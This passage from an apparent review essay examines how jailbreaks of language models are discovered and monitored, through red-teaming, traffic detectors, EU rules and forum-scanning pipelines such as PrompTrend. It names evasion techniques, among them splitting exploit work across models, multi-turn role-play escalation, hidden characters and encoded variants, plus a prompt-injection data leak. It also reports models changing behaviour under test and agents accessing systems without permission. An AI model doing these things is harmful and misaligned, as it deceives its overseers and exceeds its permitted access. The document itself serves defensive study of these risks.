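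Errors by the automated judge can also make equal success rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, but a judge puts the rates at 46% and 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems but makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Developers could avoid much of this by defining what they count, checking that the test requests are really harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one working jailbreak is useful to a developer whatever the success rate.

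A claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on how the term is defined. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-teamers try to find one strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight target questions. An answer counts if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, so a technique could meet one standard and fail the other.

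Outsiders often can't check developers' test results. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reviewers at the research institute Simula report that they could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 system card. They found similar practices at other developers. More outside testing would help. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes broad support for large public red-teaming programmes but few attempts to run them.

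Another criticism is that red-teaming has become too narrow. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and now mostly looks for flaws in individual models, missing problems that arise between models, users and their surroundings. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) adds that testers often overlook easier routes to the same harm and speculate about attackers instead of studying real ones. It recommends testing whole systems and frequently updating profiles of likely attackers from threat intelligence and the system's own records. This is a good reply to the criticism, but testers would still need fresh information from outside, which monitoring could provide.

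The tests of Fable 5.1 show why it matters to test a model in combination with others. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, but could not get a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers obtained an exploit by splitting the work into requests that looked harmless and using a less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. Testing only Fable 5.1 would not have led anyone to ask how much it contributed.

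Short schedules are harder to defend. AISI described its testing of Fable 5 as interim results from a "compressed testing window", and it was reportedly absent from the Mythos 5.1 tests, which suggests that outsiders may sometimes get no time at all. Test results also become outdated. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* acknowledges this limitation and recommends turning red-teamers' findings into tests that a developer can reuse, and automating attacks so that people can focus on the most valuable work.

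For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reran its automated red-teamer on four models, eight times each, after removing two tasks that no longer worked and adding seven. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Repeating tests is less useful if a model behaves differently when tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour.

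Automated tests can also depend on people finding new attacks. Gray Swan, which hosted the Fable 5 bounties, trains its automated attacker, Shade, partly on real attacks from its arena, where people compete to break models. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, Shade asked for help with 100 harmful questions and 100 that also had legitimate uses. It got useful information on only two, both from the second group.

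## The case for combining several kinds of monitoring with testing

Testing before release ends when the testers run out of time, and forums contain only the attacks that people choose to post. Because of these limits, supporters of a third position want developers to keep testing and, after release, to draw on several sources of evidence, including forums. Anthropic did this for Fable 5, offering bounties before launch, then retaining traffic and running a submission programme afterwards.

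The provider's own traffic is the most important addition to public monitoring, because every attack on a hosted model passes through it. If a monitoring team finds a new jailbreak on Reddit, the provider can search its logs for the prompt, count the accounts that tried it and see how often it worked. It can then add the prompt to its tests to find out whether the next model has the same weakness. The provider may also find in its logs a service that resells jailbroken access, since the service's customers' requests still reach the provider.

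Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also want red-teaming to be continuous, because changing a prompt can alter an application's behaviour even when its code stays the same.

### Recording what an application does

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for monitoring on a premise from conventional security, that no complex system is free of defects. Operators should therefore expect some attacks to succeed and prepare to detect them. Many companies already have teams that watch their computers for signs of intrusion and respond to them, and Zhang and colleagues want the same for applications built on language models.

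They consider red-teaming necessary but insufficient, and call it "episodic and anticipatory" because testers work at intervals and try the attacks they can imagine in advance. They make a similar criticism of guardrails, which check individual inputs, outputs or actions and can miss an attack spread over several steps. In one of their examples, a user proposes a harmless storytelling game, then asks how a criminal character would think, and finally asks for working code. Each message might pass a filter, but safety scores recorded across the conversation would get worse.

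The proposed monitoring follows a request through eight stages. The user sends a prompt, the application looks up the available tools, and the model receives the prompt and the list of tools, sometimes with retrieved documents or stored memories. The model then plans which tools to use, the application runs them and puts the results into a new prompt, and the model writes an answer for the user. For each of 14 threat categories, Zhang and colleagues list the stages at which an attack could enter and the records that might expose it.

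Some of these records would help catch jailbreaks. A series of near-identical requests after a refusal suggests someone is refining an attack. Invisible characters suggest someone is hiding words from a filter. For prompt injection, defenders need to know which documents the application retrieved, where they came from and whether anyone had recently changed them. A tool that should return "true" or "false" but returns instructions is also suspicious. For agents, the records should include the details of each action, such as the size of a payment, and whether a person approved it.

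Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give a similar list and add the model version and the outputs of safety detectors. Without such records, an investigator might see that an agent sent a confidential file but not which web page contained the instruction to send it. Forums are unlikely to help, since an attacker who plants instructions for one company's agent has no reason to post them.

Zhang and colleagues did not build or test the system, so they cannot say how many attacks it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They acknowledge that a legitimate but complicated instruction can look the same as a malicious one. Using a language model to inspect every request would slow the application down, so they suggest running fixed checks that take little compute on everything and using the language model only for doubtful cases, much as Fable 5's two-stage classifier does. Defenders would need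 to keep expanding the collection of suspicious patterns used in the checks, and public communities could supply some of them.

### A detector that retrains on its own labels

*JailbreaksOverTime* tests two ways of finding jailbreaks in traffic. Its dataset contains 19,650 harmless requests and about 3,900 jailbreaks, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from using a provider's traffic, so they reconstructed most of the jailbreaks.

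The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten for each day from 76 prompts on the JailbreakChat website. Half of the draws imitated novices, who were more likely to pick prompts with more net votes, and half imitated experienced users, who favoured prompts whose votes were rising fastest. The remaining 900 or so jailbreaks came mostly from the collection by Shen and colleagues. After removing duplicates and relabelling the prompts, the researchers kept only about a third of the 2,674 they had taken from that collection. Many of the discarded prompts were long role-play stories that could not be used to get a model to answer other requests. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

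The first method, the continuous detector, is a small language model that classifies a prompt before the main model answers it. People label the first month of prompts as harmless or jailbreaks, and the researchers train the detector on those labels. The detector then labels the next week's prompts, and the researchers add them to the training data, treat the detector's labels as correct and train it again. They repeat this every week without further human labelling.

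The results depend on the false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags:

| Training | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false alarm rate | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as using human labels for every prompt, which would be far too expensive to collect in practice. Retraining mattered because the attacks changed. In a separate analysis, a detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

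Self-labelling works only if attacks change slowly enough that a detector trained on this week's jailbreaks can recognise next week's. It also depends on the initial human labels. When people labelled only the first week, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels did slightly worse than no retraining, missing 2.5% of jailbreaks instead of 2.0% at a 1% false alarm rate. An attack unlike earlier ones could cause lasting damage, because the detector would label it harmless and then train on the mistake. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

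The simulation probably made the task easier too. It made 3,000 draws from 76 prompts, so each prompt appeared about 40 times on average, with different harmful requests. The detector therefore had many chances to recognise wording it had already seen. This repetition is partly realistic because real users also copy popular prompts, but the result is weaker evidence about attacks that people write for themselves.

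Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Jailbreaks make up about a sixth of the dataset but are probably much rarer in real traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks in a million prompts and flag 999 harmless prompts, so about half of its alarms would be false. At a 1% rate, it would flag 9,990 harmless prompts, and ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Blocking flagged prompts automatically would inconvenience many ordinary users, and checking them by hand would require many reviewers.

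### A detector that tests what a prompt does

The second method, active monitoring, needs no training on jailbreaks. It checks whether a suspicious prompt can make a model answer other harmful requests, in three steps:

1. An automated moderation tool checks the model's reply to the user. If the reply is harmless, the process stops, which keeps costs down because most traffic goes no further.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it and puts a placeholder where the request was. It does this correctly 95% of the time.
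3. The system fills the placeholder with ten known harmful requests, one at a time, and sends each version to a small model, Mistral 7B. Each request concerns a different type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If the replies contain at least five types, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm helps to separate universal jailbreaks from other prompts that produced a harmful reply. A long prompt written for one purpose may lead the model to ignore the new requests and keep answering the original one, so all ten replies contain the same type of harm. If the prompt is too weak, the model refuses. Only a technique that works for many requests should produce many types of harm. Active monitoring will therefore usually miss narrow jailbreaks, some of which could be very dangerous.

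At a 1% false alarm rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 18.5% of all attempts, including those that failed. A provider may not mind missing failed attempts, although those attempts could show which techniques people are still developing.

The continuous detector did much better on the main dataset, but active monitoring did better on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested both on AutoDAN and GCG, two families of computer-generated attack that were already known to researchers but absent from the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful replies, active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts, while the continuous detector caught 10% and 14%. The researchers attribute active monitoring's misses to its second step, which has trouble separating the parts of a prompt when some of the text is nonsense.

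A provider could run both methods, but the study found that attacks that evade one are more likely to evade the other. Of the jailbreaks that the continuous detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful reply, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those, or about 43% of all the detector's misses. If the two methods' errors had been independent, active monitoring would have caught about 81.5% of the misses, the same share as for all jailbreak attempts.

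Combining the methods reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 0.2% to 0.1%, while false alarms rose from 1% to 1.1%. That is a small gain on familiar attacks. The larger benefit would come when active monitoring finds a new kind of attack and an analyst confirms it, because the provider could then add examples to the continuous detector's training data.

The same reasoning applies to combining red-teaming with monitoring of traffic and forums. Adding a method helps most if it finds attacks that the others miss, but *JailbreaksOverTime* does not measure how much the attacks found by these three methods overlap. It also excludes attacks that take several messages, but Anthropic's automated red-teamer used up to 400 turns against Fable 5. To catch these, providers would need detectors that examine whole conversations, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

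### Who can monitor traffic

Both detectors need users' prompts, and active monitoring also needs the model's replies, but neither needs the model's parameters. So the provider of a hosted model can run them on all its traffic, and a company that builds an application on the model can run them on its own users' conversations.

Academics and other outsiders usually have no traffic to monitor, and neither do developers of open-weight models once people run their own copies. Zhang and colleagues argue that proper audit logging is impossible for someone who can only send prompts to a closed system and read the replies. They ask cloud companies to offer researchers limited records that do not reveal how the model works.

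The case for watching forums is therefore stronger for people who have no user traffic to monitor than for large providers. A hospital that wants early warning of attacks on its chatbot can read the same public posts as OpenAI, and it may have few other ways to learn what is happening elsewhere. A provider needs the posts less, although it can learn more from each one by checking it against its own records.

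### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes testing and several kinds of monitoring. The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, it creates no new obligations but describes one way to meet the binding ones in the AI Act. Companies that sign can expect simpler supervision, focused on whether they follow the Code. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they may also comply in another way.

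The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

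Under Measure 1.2, a company that signs must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Red-teaming is one suggested way to evaluate the model. The company also runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

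Monitoring after release comes under Measure 3.5, which gives eleven example methods:

| Source of evidence | Example methods |
|---|---|
| Reports from outsiders | User feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; bug bounties |
| Public sources | Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media |
| The company's own records | Privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs; breaches of the rules of use; information that outsiders cannot see, such as a model's hidden reasoning |
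| Research and consultation | Community evaluations and leaderboards; support for scientific studies; discussions with affected groups |

Signatories must consider these methods but don't have to use all of them. The Code suggests watching "public forums, and/or social media for patterns of use", which is less demanding than what Gasmi and colleagues propose. A company could follow the suggestion by studying how people use its model, without collecting or testing any jailbreaks.

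Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may skip this if it can show that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

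Under the Code, companies use monitoring both to design tests and to decide when to reassess a model. Before testing, they gather information from outside sources, such as web searches and incident databases, and use it to design their evaluations. After release, they must update their report on the model, including another full assessment, if they have reason to believe their case for its safety has been seriously undermined. For their most capable models, they must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

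The Code leaves the company to decide how often to check forums, how quickly to test what turns up there, and whether a new jailbreak is serious enough to require a new assessment. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks probably would be, but a narrow one might not. Monitoring under the Code can prompt new tests, but the company still decides what they contain.

### Enforcement in 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

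The Commission has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The AI Office also depends on companies to disclose problems. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reported the criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* and described new channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models to report suspected violations.

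The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The requests followed the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without permission. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

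It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Both incidents concern what AI agents did during testing rather than jailbreaks by users, so any investigations could clarify how closely companies must monitor their own models without settling whether they must also monitor public forums.

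## How a system for monitoring public attack discovery works

The EU's Code suggests that companies watch public forums but does not explain how to pick out a working jailbreak from the other posts. Gasmi and colleagues describe one method, PrompTrend, in detail. It collects posts, filters them twice, merges near-duplicates, records how each attack spreads, tests the attacks on language models and alerts defenders to the worst ones. In the published study, they carried out only some of these steps, on a small set of attacks.

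### Collecting posts

PrompTrend has a separate collector for each platform, which checks for new posts every hour. The Reddit collector reads r/ChatGPT, r/PromptEngineering and r/LocalLLaMA. It prioritises threads with more than 0.3 comments per upvote, because Gasmi and colleagues treat discussion as a sign of an important discovery. A thread with 100 upvotes and 40 comments would therefore get priority over one with 1,000 upvotes and 200 comments. The GitHub collector searches code, issues and discussions. The system also reads public Discord servers about AI, and on X it follows security researchers and collects whole conversations instead of single posts. Specialised security forums are the fifth source.

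The choice of sources matters because filters cannot recover a post that the collectors never read. The three subreddits do not include r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which was still open at the time of the study. PrompTrend also shifts its effort towards sources where it has found attacks before. This saves work but could delay the discovery of a new community, which has no record yet.

The closest working counterpart, described in *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026), looks for ordinary cyber threats, such as phishing and malware, rather than jailbreaks. It ran every hour from 16 March to 16 April 2026 and read posts on X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord. It started with about 100 search terms in nine languages and wrote 15,965 new queries as topics emerged. About 8% of its final reports depended entirely on posts that these new queries found.

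TIBlender also looks for new sources. On Telegram, it starts from a few channels and follows their links and the platform's recommendations to others. On Discord, software collects invitation links, but an analyst decides which servers to join. Most candidate sources may turn out to be useless. *CTI Dataset Construction from Telegram* (2025) considered 150 channels and kept 12.

### Filtering by keyword and by meaning

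PrompTrend's first filter searches posts for 127 terms related to attacks on language models. Gasmi and colleagues adapted the terms from two public catalogues of AI security risks, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, and designed the list to grow as new slang turns up in the collected posts. Each post gets a relevance score based on the density and context of these terms, and posts that score above 0.7 go on to the next step. The paper gives no formula for the score, so a reader can't tell how strict this threshold is.

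Keyword filters take little compute, but they miss posts that use other words. When cleaning the 2023 jailbreak collection, *JailbreaksOverTime* searched 1,638 prompts for phrases that often appear in universal jailbreaks. The search returned 318 prompts, of which 223 were universal jailbreaks, and a manual review of the other 1,320 found 715 more. So 70% of the results were universal jailbreaks, but the search found only 24% of the total. PrompTrend's terms are probably broader than these phrases, so its filter would miss less and let more irrelevant posts through.

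In the second filter, a language model judges each remaining post's technical sophistication, relevance to security and potential harm, and whether the attack is practical. The system combines these judgements into a final relevance score. Unlike a keyword search, a language model can distinguish a new attack from a news story about an old one. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) cites tests in which chatbots achieved an F1 score of up to 0.94 when sorting threat-related posts on Twitter. F1 is an average of precision, the share of flagged posts that are real threats, and recall, the share of real threats that the system flags. However, the paper also concludes that such work still needs human oversight.

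Gasmi and colleagues report that the first filter reduces about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates (about 2%), and the second reduces those to 2,800 unique finds (6.5% of the candidates), so one post in 750 becomes a find. They report a filtering efficiency of 98%, but that figure measures only the share of posts the first filter discards. A filter that discarded 98% of posts at random would get the same score.

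### Why most alarms can be false

Working attacks are rare even among posts that contain the right keywords, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as in traffic monitoring. Suppose that 100 of the 43,000 daily candidates are real, and that the second filter catches 95% of real attacks and wrongly passes 2% of everything else. It finds 95 real attacks but also passes 858 of the other 42,900 candidates. Nine out of ten finds are false, even though both rates seem good. For real finds to outnumber false ones, the filter would have to pass less than 0.22% of the irrelevant candidates.

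A filter can have a good F1 score on a test and still pass far more harmless posts than real attacks. If half the posts in the test are threats and the filter has precision and recall of 94%, it wrongly passes 6% of the harmless posts. Among the 43,000 candidates, the same filter would pass 94 of the 100 real attacks and 2,574 harmless posts. Its precision would fall from 94% to 3.5% because threats are much rarer among the candidates than in the test.

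*JailbreaksOverTime* searched ordinary chatbot conversations for jailbreaks by generating a reply to each prompt and checking the replies with a moderation tool. The tool flagged about 1,200 replies as harmful. The researchers read all the prompts behind them and found 54 jailbreaks, so more than 95% of the alarms were false.

Another filter helps if its mistakes differ from those of the filter before it. With the same error rates and independent errors, it would reduce the 95 real and 858 false finds to about 90 and 17. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would remove nothing. TIBlender tries to avoid shared mistakes by using two language models from different companies as judges. Neither sees the other's verdict, and the system publishes a report only if both approve. The judges can also ask for more evidence, for up to three rounds.

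Two security engineers checked 1,000 of TIBlender's reports and found that about 2% did not describe a threat that a defender could act on. It would be harder to make a jailbreak monitor this accurate, because TIBlender can look up a suspicious web address or software flaw in existing databases, while the only way to find out whether a new jailbreak works is to try it.

Gasmi and colleagues do not report an error rate for either of PrompTrend's filters, so it is unknown how many of the 2,800 daily finds would be real. They checked 10% of the extracted attacks by hand, but only to confirm that the system had copied them correctly and kept their meaning.

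### Merging near-duplicates

People repost jailbreaks with small changes, and a defender doesn't want a separate alert for each copy. To find the copies, a program converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be drawn as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

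cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but suppose an embedding had only three, which measured how much a prompt relies on role play, claims of authority and encoding. Prompt A is (4, 3, 0), prompt B is (3, 4, 0) and prompt C is (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The similarity of A and B is (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / 25 = 0.96, and the similarity of A and C is (4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.36. PrompTrend merges prompts at a threshold of 0.85, so it would treat A and B as one attack and keep C separate.

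If the similarity threshold is too high, analysts see the same attack many times, and if it is too low, the system merges attacks that need different fixes. In the 2023 study, a slight rewording made one jailbreak much more effective. A system that merged the two versions and tested only the older one would have underestimated the danger. PrompTrend's database is supposed to keep every variant and its origin, but the published study reduced each group of near-duplicates to one prompt for testing.

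TIBlender groups posts about the same attack in two ways. It merges posts that contain technical details, such as web addresses or file fingerprints, if they share at least 25% of all the different details they contain. For example, a post with three web addresses and a post with two would merge if they had one address in common, because they would share one of four different addresses. Posts without such details join an existing group if their cosine similarity to it is at least 0.75. A language model then splits any group that seems to mix separate attacks.

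Merging posts from different platforms can reveal an attack that no single post describes fully. In April 2026, people on Discord shared a news article about malware in downloads from CPUID, which makes tools for checking computer hardware. Reddit users reported tampered versions of two CPUID programs, and posts on X described a redirect to a malicious file. TIBlender combined these posts into a single report that identified the affected versions and the server to block.

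### Recording how an attack spreads

PrompTrend stores the original text of each attack along with 47 pieces of information about it, which cover when and where it appeared, how people reacted to it and which techniques it uses. An analyst could use the dates to see whether two communities discovered an attack separately or one copied it from the other. The design also calls for looking for accounts or communities that carry attacks from one platform to another, so that defenders can watch them more closely.

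It is unclear how much this social information would help. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) tested whether Twitter posts help predict which software flaws attackers will use. A model that used the posts did no better than one that used the short official description of each flaw. Collecting the posts also took considerable work, and predictions had to wait until enough people had commented. But new jailbreaks have no official descriptions, so forum posts may be more useful for them.

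Posts without technical details, which made up 77.5% of TIBlender's collection, can still help establish that a threat is real. When Nakano and colleagues ran the system without these posts, the number of reports fell from 8,288 to 1,890 because the judges no longer had enough evidence to approve the rest. Comments that contain no attack, such as complaints that a prompt has stopped working, might likewise be useful in monitoring jailbreaks.

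### Trying the attacks on models

PrompTrend changes each attack in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sends every version to each target model. The study tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Software sorts the replies into refusals, harmful answers, ambiguous answers and technical errors, and people review the unclear cases.

Almost half the replies in the study, or about 90,000, were ambiguous. Gasmi and colleagues report that three people judged a random sample of 2,000 and mostly agreed with one another. They do not say how many of the rest anyone read.

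The 71 changes help find variants before other people do, but an altered version can succeed even if the version people are sharing does not. An analyst assessing the current threat therefore also needs the result for the original prompt.

Testing at the stated scale would be difficult. Trying 2,800 finds a day, each in 71 versions on nine models, would take about 1.8 million requests a day. Gasmi and colleagues limited themselves to ten requests a second, or 864,000 a day. If that limit covered all nine models together, each day's finds would take about two days to test, and the system would fall further behind every day. A real deployment would have to test fewer versions or choose which attacks to test first.

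After testing, PrompTrend produces a card for each attack with its severity score, test results and history. It is designed to send alerts about critical attacks immediately and process the others in batches. It then retests each attack after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. If an attack works at 30 days but fails at 90, defenders know only that it stopped working sometime in between. More frequent tests would give a better estimate of when it stopped, and a provider could also retest after every update to its model.

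### What the published study ran

The study covers attacks collected from January to May 2025, which is much less than the design describes:

| Part of the system | Design | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 2,800 unique finds a day | 352 candidates in five months |
| Platforms | Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and security forums | Final attacks from all of these except X |
| Retests | After 7, 30, 90 and 180 days | Left for later |
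| Spread between platforms | Followed over time | Left for later |
| Influential accounts | Identified from patterns of spread | Left for later |
| Warnings to developers | Within 48 hours for severity scores of 80 or more | Highest score was 47 |

The diagram of a jailbreak moving from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and Twitter, and finally to Reddit shows a hypothetical case. Gasmi and colleagues label it illustrative and say they left the tracking for later because of time constraints. Their data therefore can't show that attacks usually follow this route or that a monitor would notice them on the way.

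The daily funnel does not match the dataset either. At 2,800 finds a day, the system would have collected about 420,000 in five months. The study had 352 candidates, fewer than three a day. Only 312 of them were in a usable format, and 198 remained after merging. The researchers may have studied a small sample, or the funnel may describe what they expect from a full deployment, but they do not explain the difference. PrompTrend's stated volume is roughly 75 times that of TIBlender, which collected about 28,000 posts a day from four platforms.

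The number of tests is also inconsistent. Trying 198 attacks in 71 versions on nine models takes 126,522 requests (the paper gives 126,414). Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 and attribute the extra requests to retries after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, which suggests that they tested all 312 usable candidates, including the near-duplicates. If so, attacks that people had copied often would count several times in the results.

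Gasmi and colleagues also claim that by concentrating on productive sources, PrompTrend collects 73% less data and still covers 94% of significant discussions. To calculate the 94%, they would need to know how many significant discussions the system missed. They could have taken a random sample of all posts, had people mark the significant discussions and counted how many the system kept. If it had kept 47 out of 50, the estimate would be 94%. But if significant discussions were as rare as finds are in the daily funnel, people would have to read about 37,500 posts to identify 50. The paper doesn't describe any such check, so the 94% is unsupported.

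### From a find to a fix

To confirm an attack after a successful replay, someone still has to decide whether the output is dangerous, whether the developer meant to block it and whether the technique works for other requests. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) warns that the company can't always verify its information, which comes partly from direct contact with criminals. The active monitoring method from *JailbreaksOverTime* could automate part of this confirmation, but an analyst would have to check narrow jailbreaks separately.

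Cisco has a working system that finds publicly reported attacks on language models and updates the guardrails that protect its customers' AI applications. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Every night, software collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It scores each item, partly by the credibility of the source, and queues the most important ones for analysts. A language model drafts a report, which an analyst then corrects.

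If the attack has recognisable wording, the analyst writes a rule that blocks text matching a pattern. Cisco tests the rule on a large collection of stored prompts to see whether it would block harmless ones, then releases it to customers gradually. Such a rule is quick to write but easy to evade by rewording the attack, so Cisco also generates many examples of the new attack and trains its classifiers on them. A new classifier takes several days to weeks to release because it can change decisions about unrelated prompts. Cisco keeps older versions available so that it can reverse a bad update.

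Swanda and colleagues do not list Reddit or Discord among their automatic sources, although analysts can add items themselves. The system may therefore learn of many attacks only after a researcher has written about them. A forum collector could still be added to the front of the pipeline. Cisco controls the guardrails, so it can update them without help from the developer of the underlying model.

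Developers can carry out the same steps within one company. Anthropic says on its *threat intelligence* page that it detects misuse through open sources, its own tools and outside partners, and uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies. An independent monitoring team would have to report its findings to the developer, which might not respond. Gasmi and colleagues planned to notify developers within 48 hours and wait 90 days before publishing, but only for attacks that scored at least 80. No attack in the study scored above 47, so none qualified for notification.

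The US think tank CNAS (2026) has proposed a more formal system, in which the US government would collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and decide how to respond. It also proposes monthly meetings between model providers, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. If a jailbreak posted on a forum worked on several companies' models, a central office could alert all the affected developers.

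### Measuring what the system misses

Checking the attacks a monitor reports shows how many are false, but estimating how many it missed requires checking what it discarded. Nakano and colleagues did this for two of TIBlender's filters. Of the system's 184,240 groups of posts, it discarded 172,683 as low severity, and its judges rejected another 3,269. Two engineers checked 1,000 groups from each set and found that 0.6% of the low-severity sample and 0.9% of the judge-rejected sample described threats the system should have reported.

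At a rate of 0.6%, the larger set of 172,683 would contain about 1,000 missed threats. TIBlender published 8,288 reports, of which about 8,100 were correct if the 2% error rate holds. It therefore reported roughly 88% of the threats that reached these two filters. This estimate is uncertain because the engineers found only six missed threats in the larger set, and the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. The estimate also leaves out threats that the system lost earlier, when it chose sources, removed short posts or formed groups. Nakano and colleagues did not measure those losses.

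Another way to measure recall is to check how many attacks on an independent list the monitor found. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 21,501 flaws in open-source software. About 42% had come up in public GitHub discussions before their formal disclosure, with a median lead of 39 days. Even a perfect monitor of those discussions would have given no early warning of the other 58%. Nobody has a comparable official list of jailbreaks.

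A provider could use the jailbreaks from its bug bounty as a partial substitute, but one company's list can be misleading. Earlier research that used Twitter posts to predict attacks often relied on a single security company, Symantec, to establish which flaws attackers had used. *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors* (2020) found that this biased the predictions towards certain flaws. A jailbreak monitor tuned to one developer's bounty could likewise become good at finding the attacks that the bounty rewards but miss others.

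Tests on labelled data give some idea of how inaccurate automated reading can be. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) used language models to identify the attack techniques described in 105 security reports. The system found 46.4% of the techniques that people had marked, and only 19% of its answers were correct. An older tool without a language model found 15.8%, and about the same share of its answers were correct. The system also listed about 20 techniques per thread in 100 threads from underground forums, but the accuracy figures come only from the security reports. Forum posts are usually less clearly written than these reports, so they may be harder to interpret.

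*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) presents an open-source pipeline for tracking attacks on AI agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The pipeline searches the web, news feeds and vulnerability databases, and uses a language model to analyse items that score at least 0.70 for relevance. It merges duplicates by comparing the spelling of two terms, and uses a language model to resolve doubtful cases.

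The researchers tested the pipeline on one known incident, in which hidden instructions in a public GitHub file led an agent to leak private data. The system labelled the attack correctly, but the search that found the article already contained the words "GitHub MCP prompt injection private repository", so the test doesn't show that the system can discover a new attack. Shen, Toyoda and Leung say they still need to measure precision and recall on more incidents, and they advise having an analyst review the results before anyone uses them to restrict a tool.

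## How discovered attacks are scored for severity

A monitor that collected thousands of attacks a day would find more than its analysts could handle. The analysts would have to choose which attacks to test first, which working ones to fix first, and which to report immediately to a developer or government. If they handled attacks in order of arrival, a prompt that makes a chatbot swear could delay work on one that makes it write ransomware.

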